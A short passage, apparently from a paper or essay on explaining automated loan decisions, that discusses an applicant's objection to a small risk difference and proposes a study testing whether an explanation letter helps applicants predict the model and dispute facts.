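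She may still reasonably object that a difference of 2 in 100 is a poor reason to refuse her, since by the letter's figures 94 in 100 people like her kept up their payments. Chen and colleagues point out that loan applicants may care most about what the model does and where it goes wrong, because they want to know how to appeal. To test whether the letter helps with this, a lender could give some readers the full letter and others only the list of reasons, then ask both groups what the model would do with several changed applications and which facts they would dispute.
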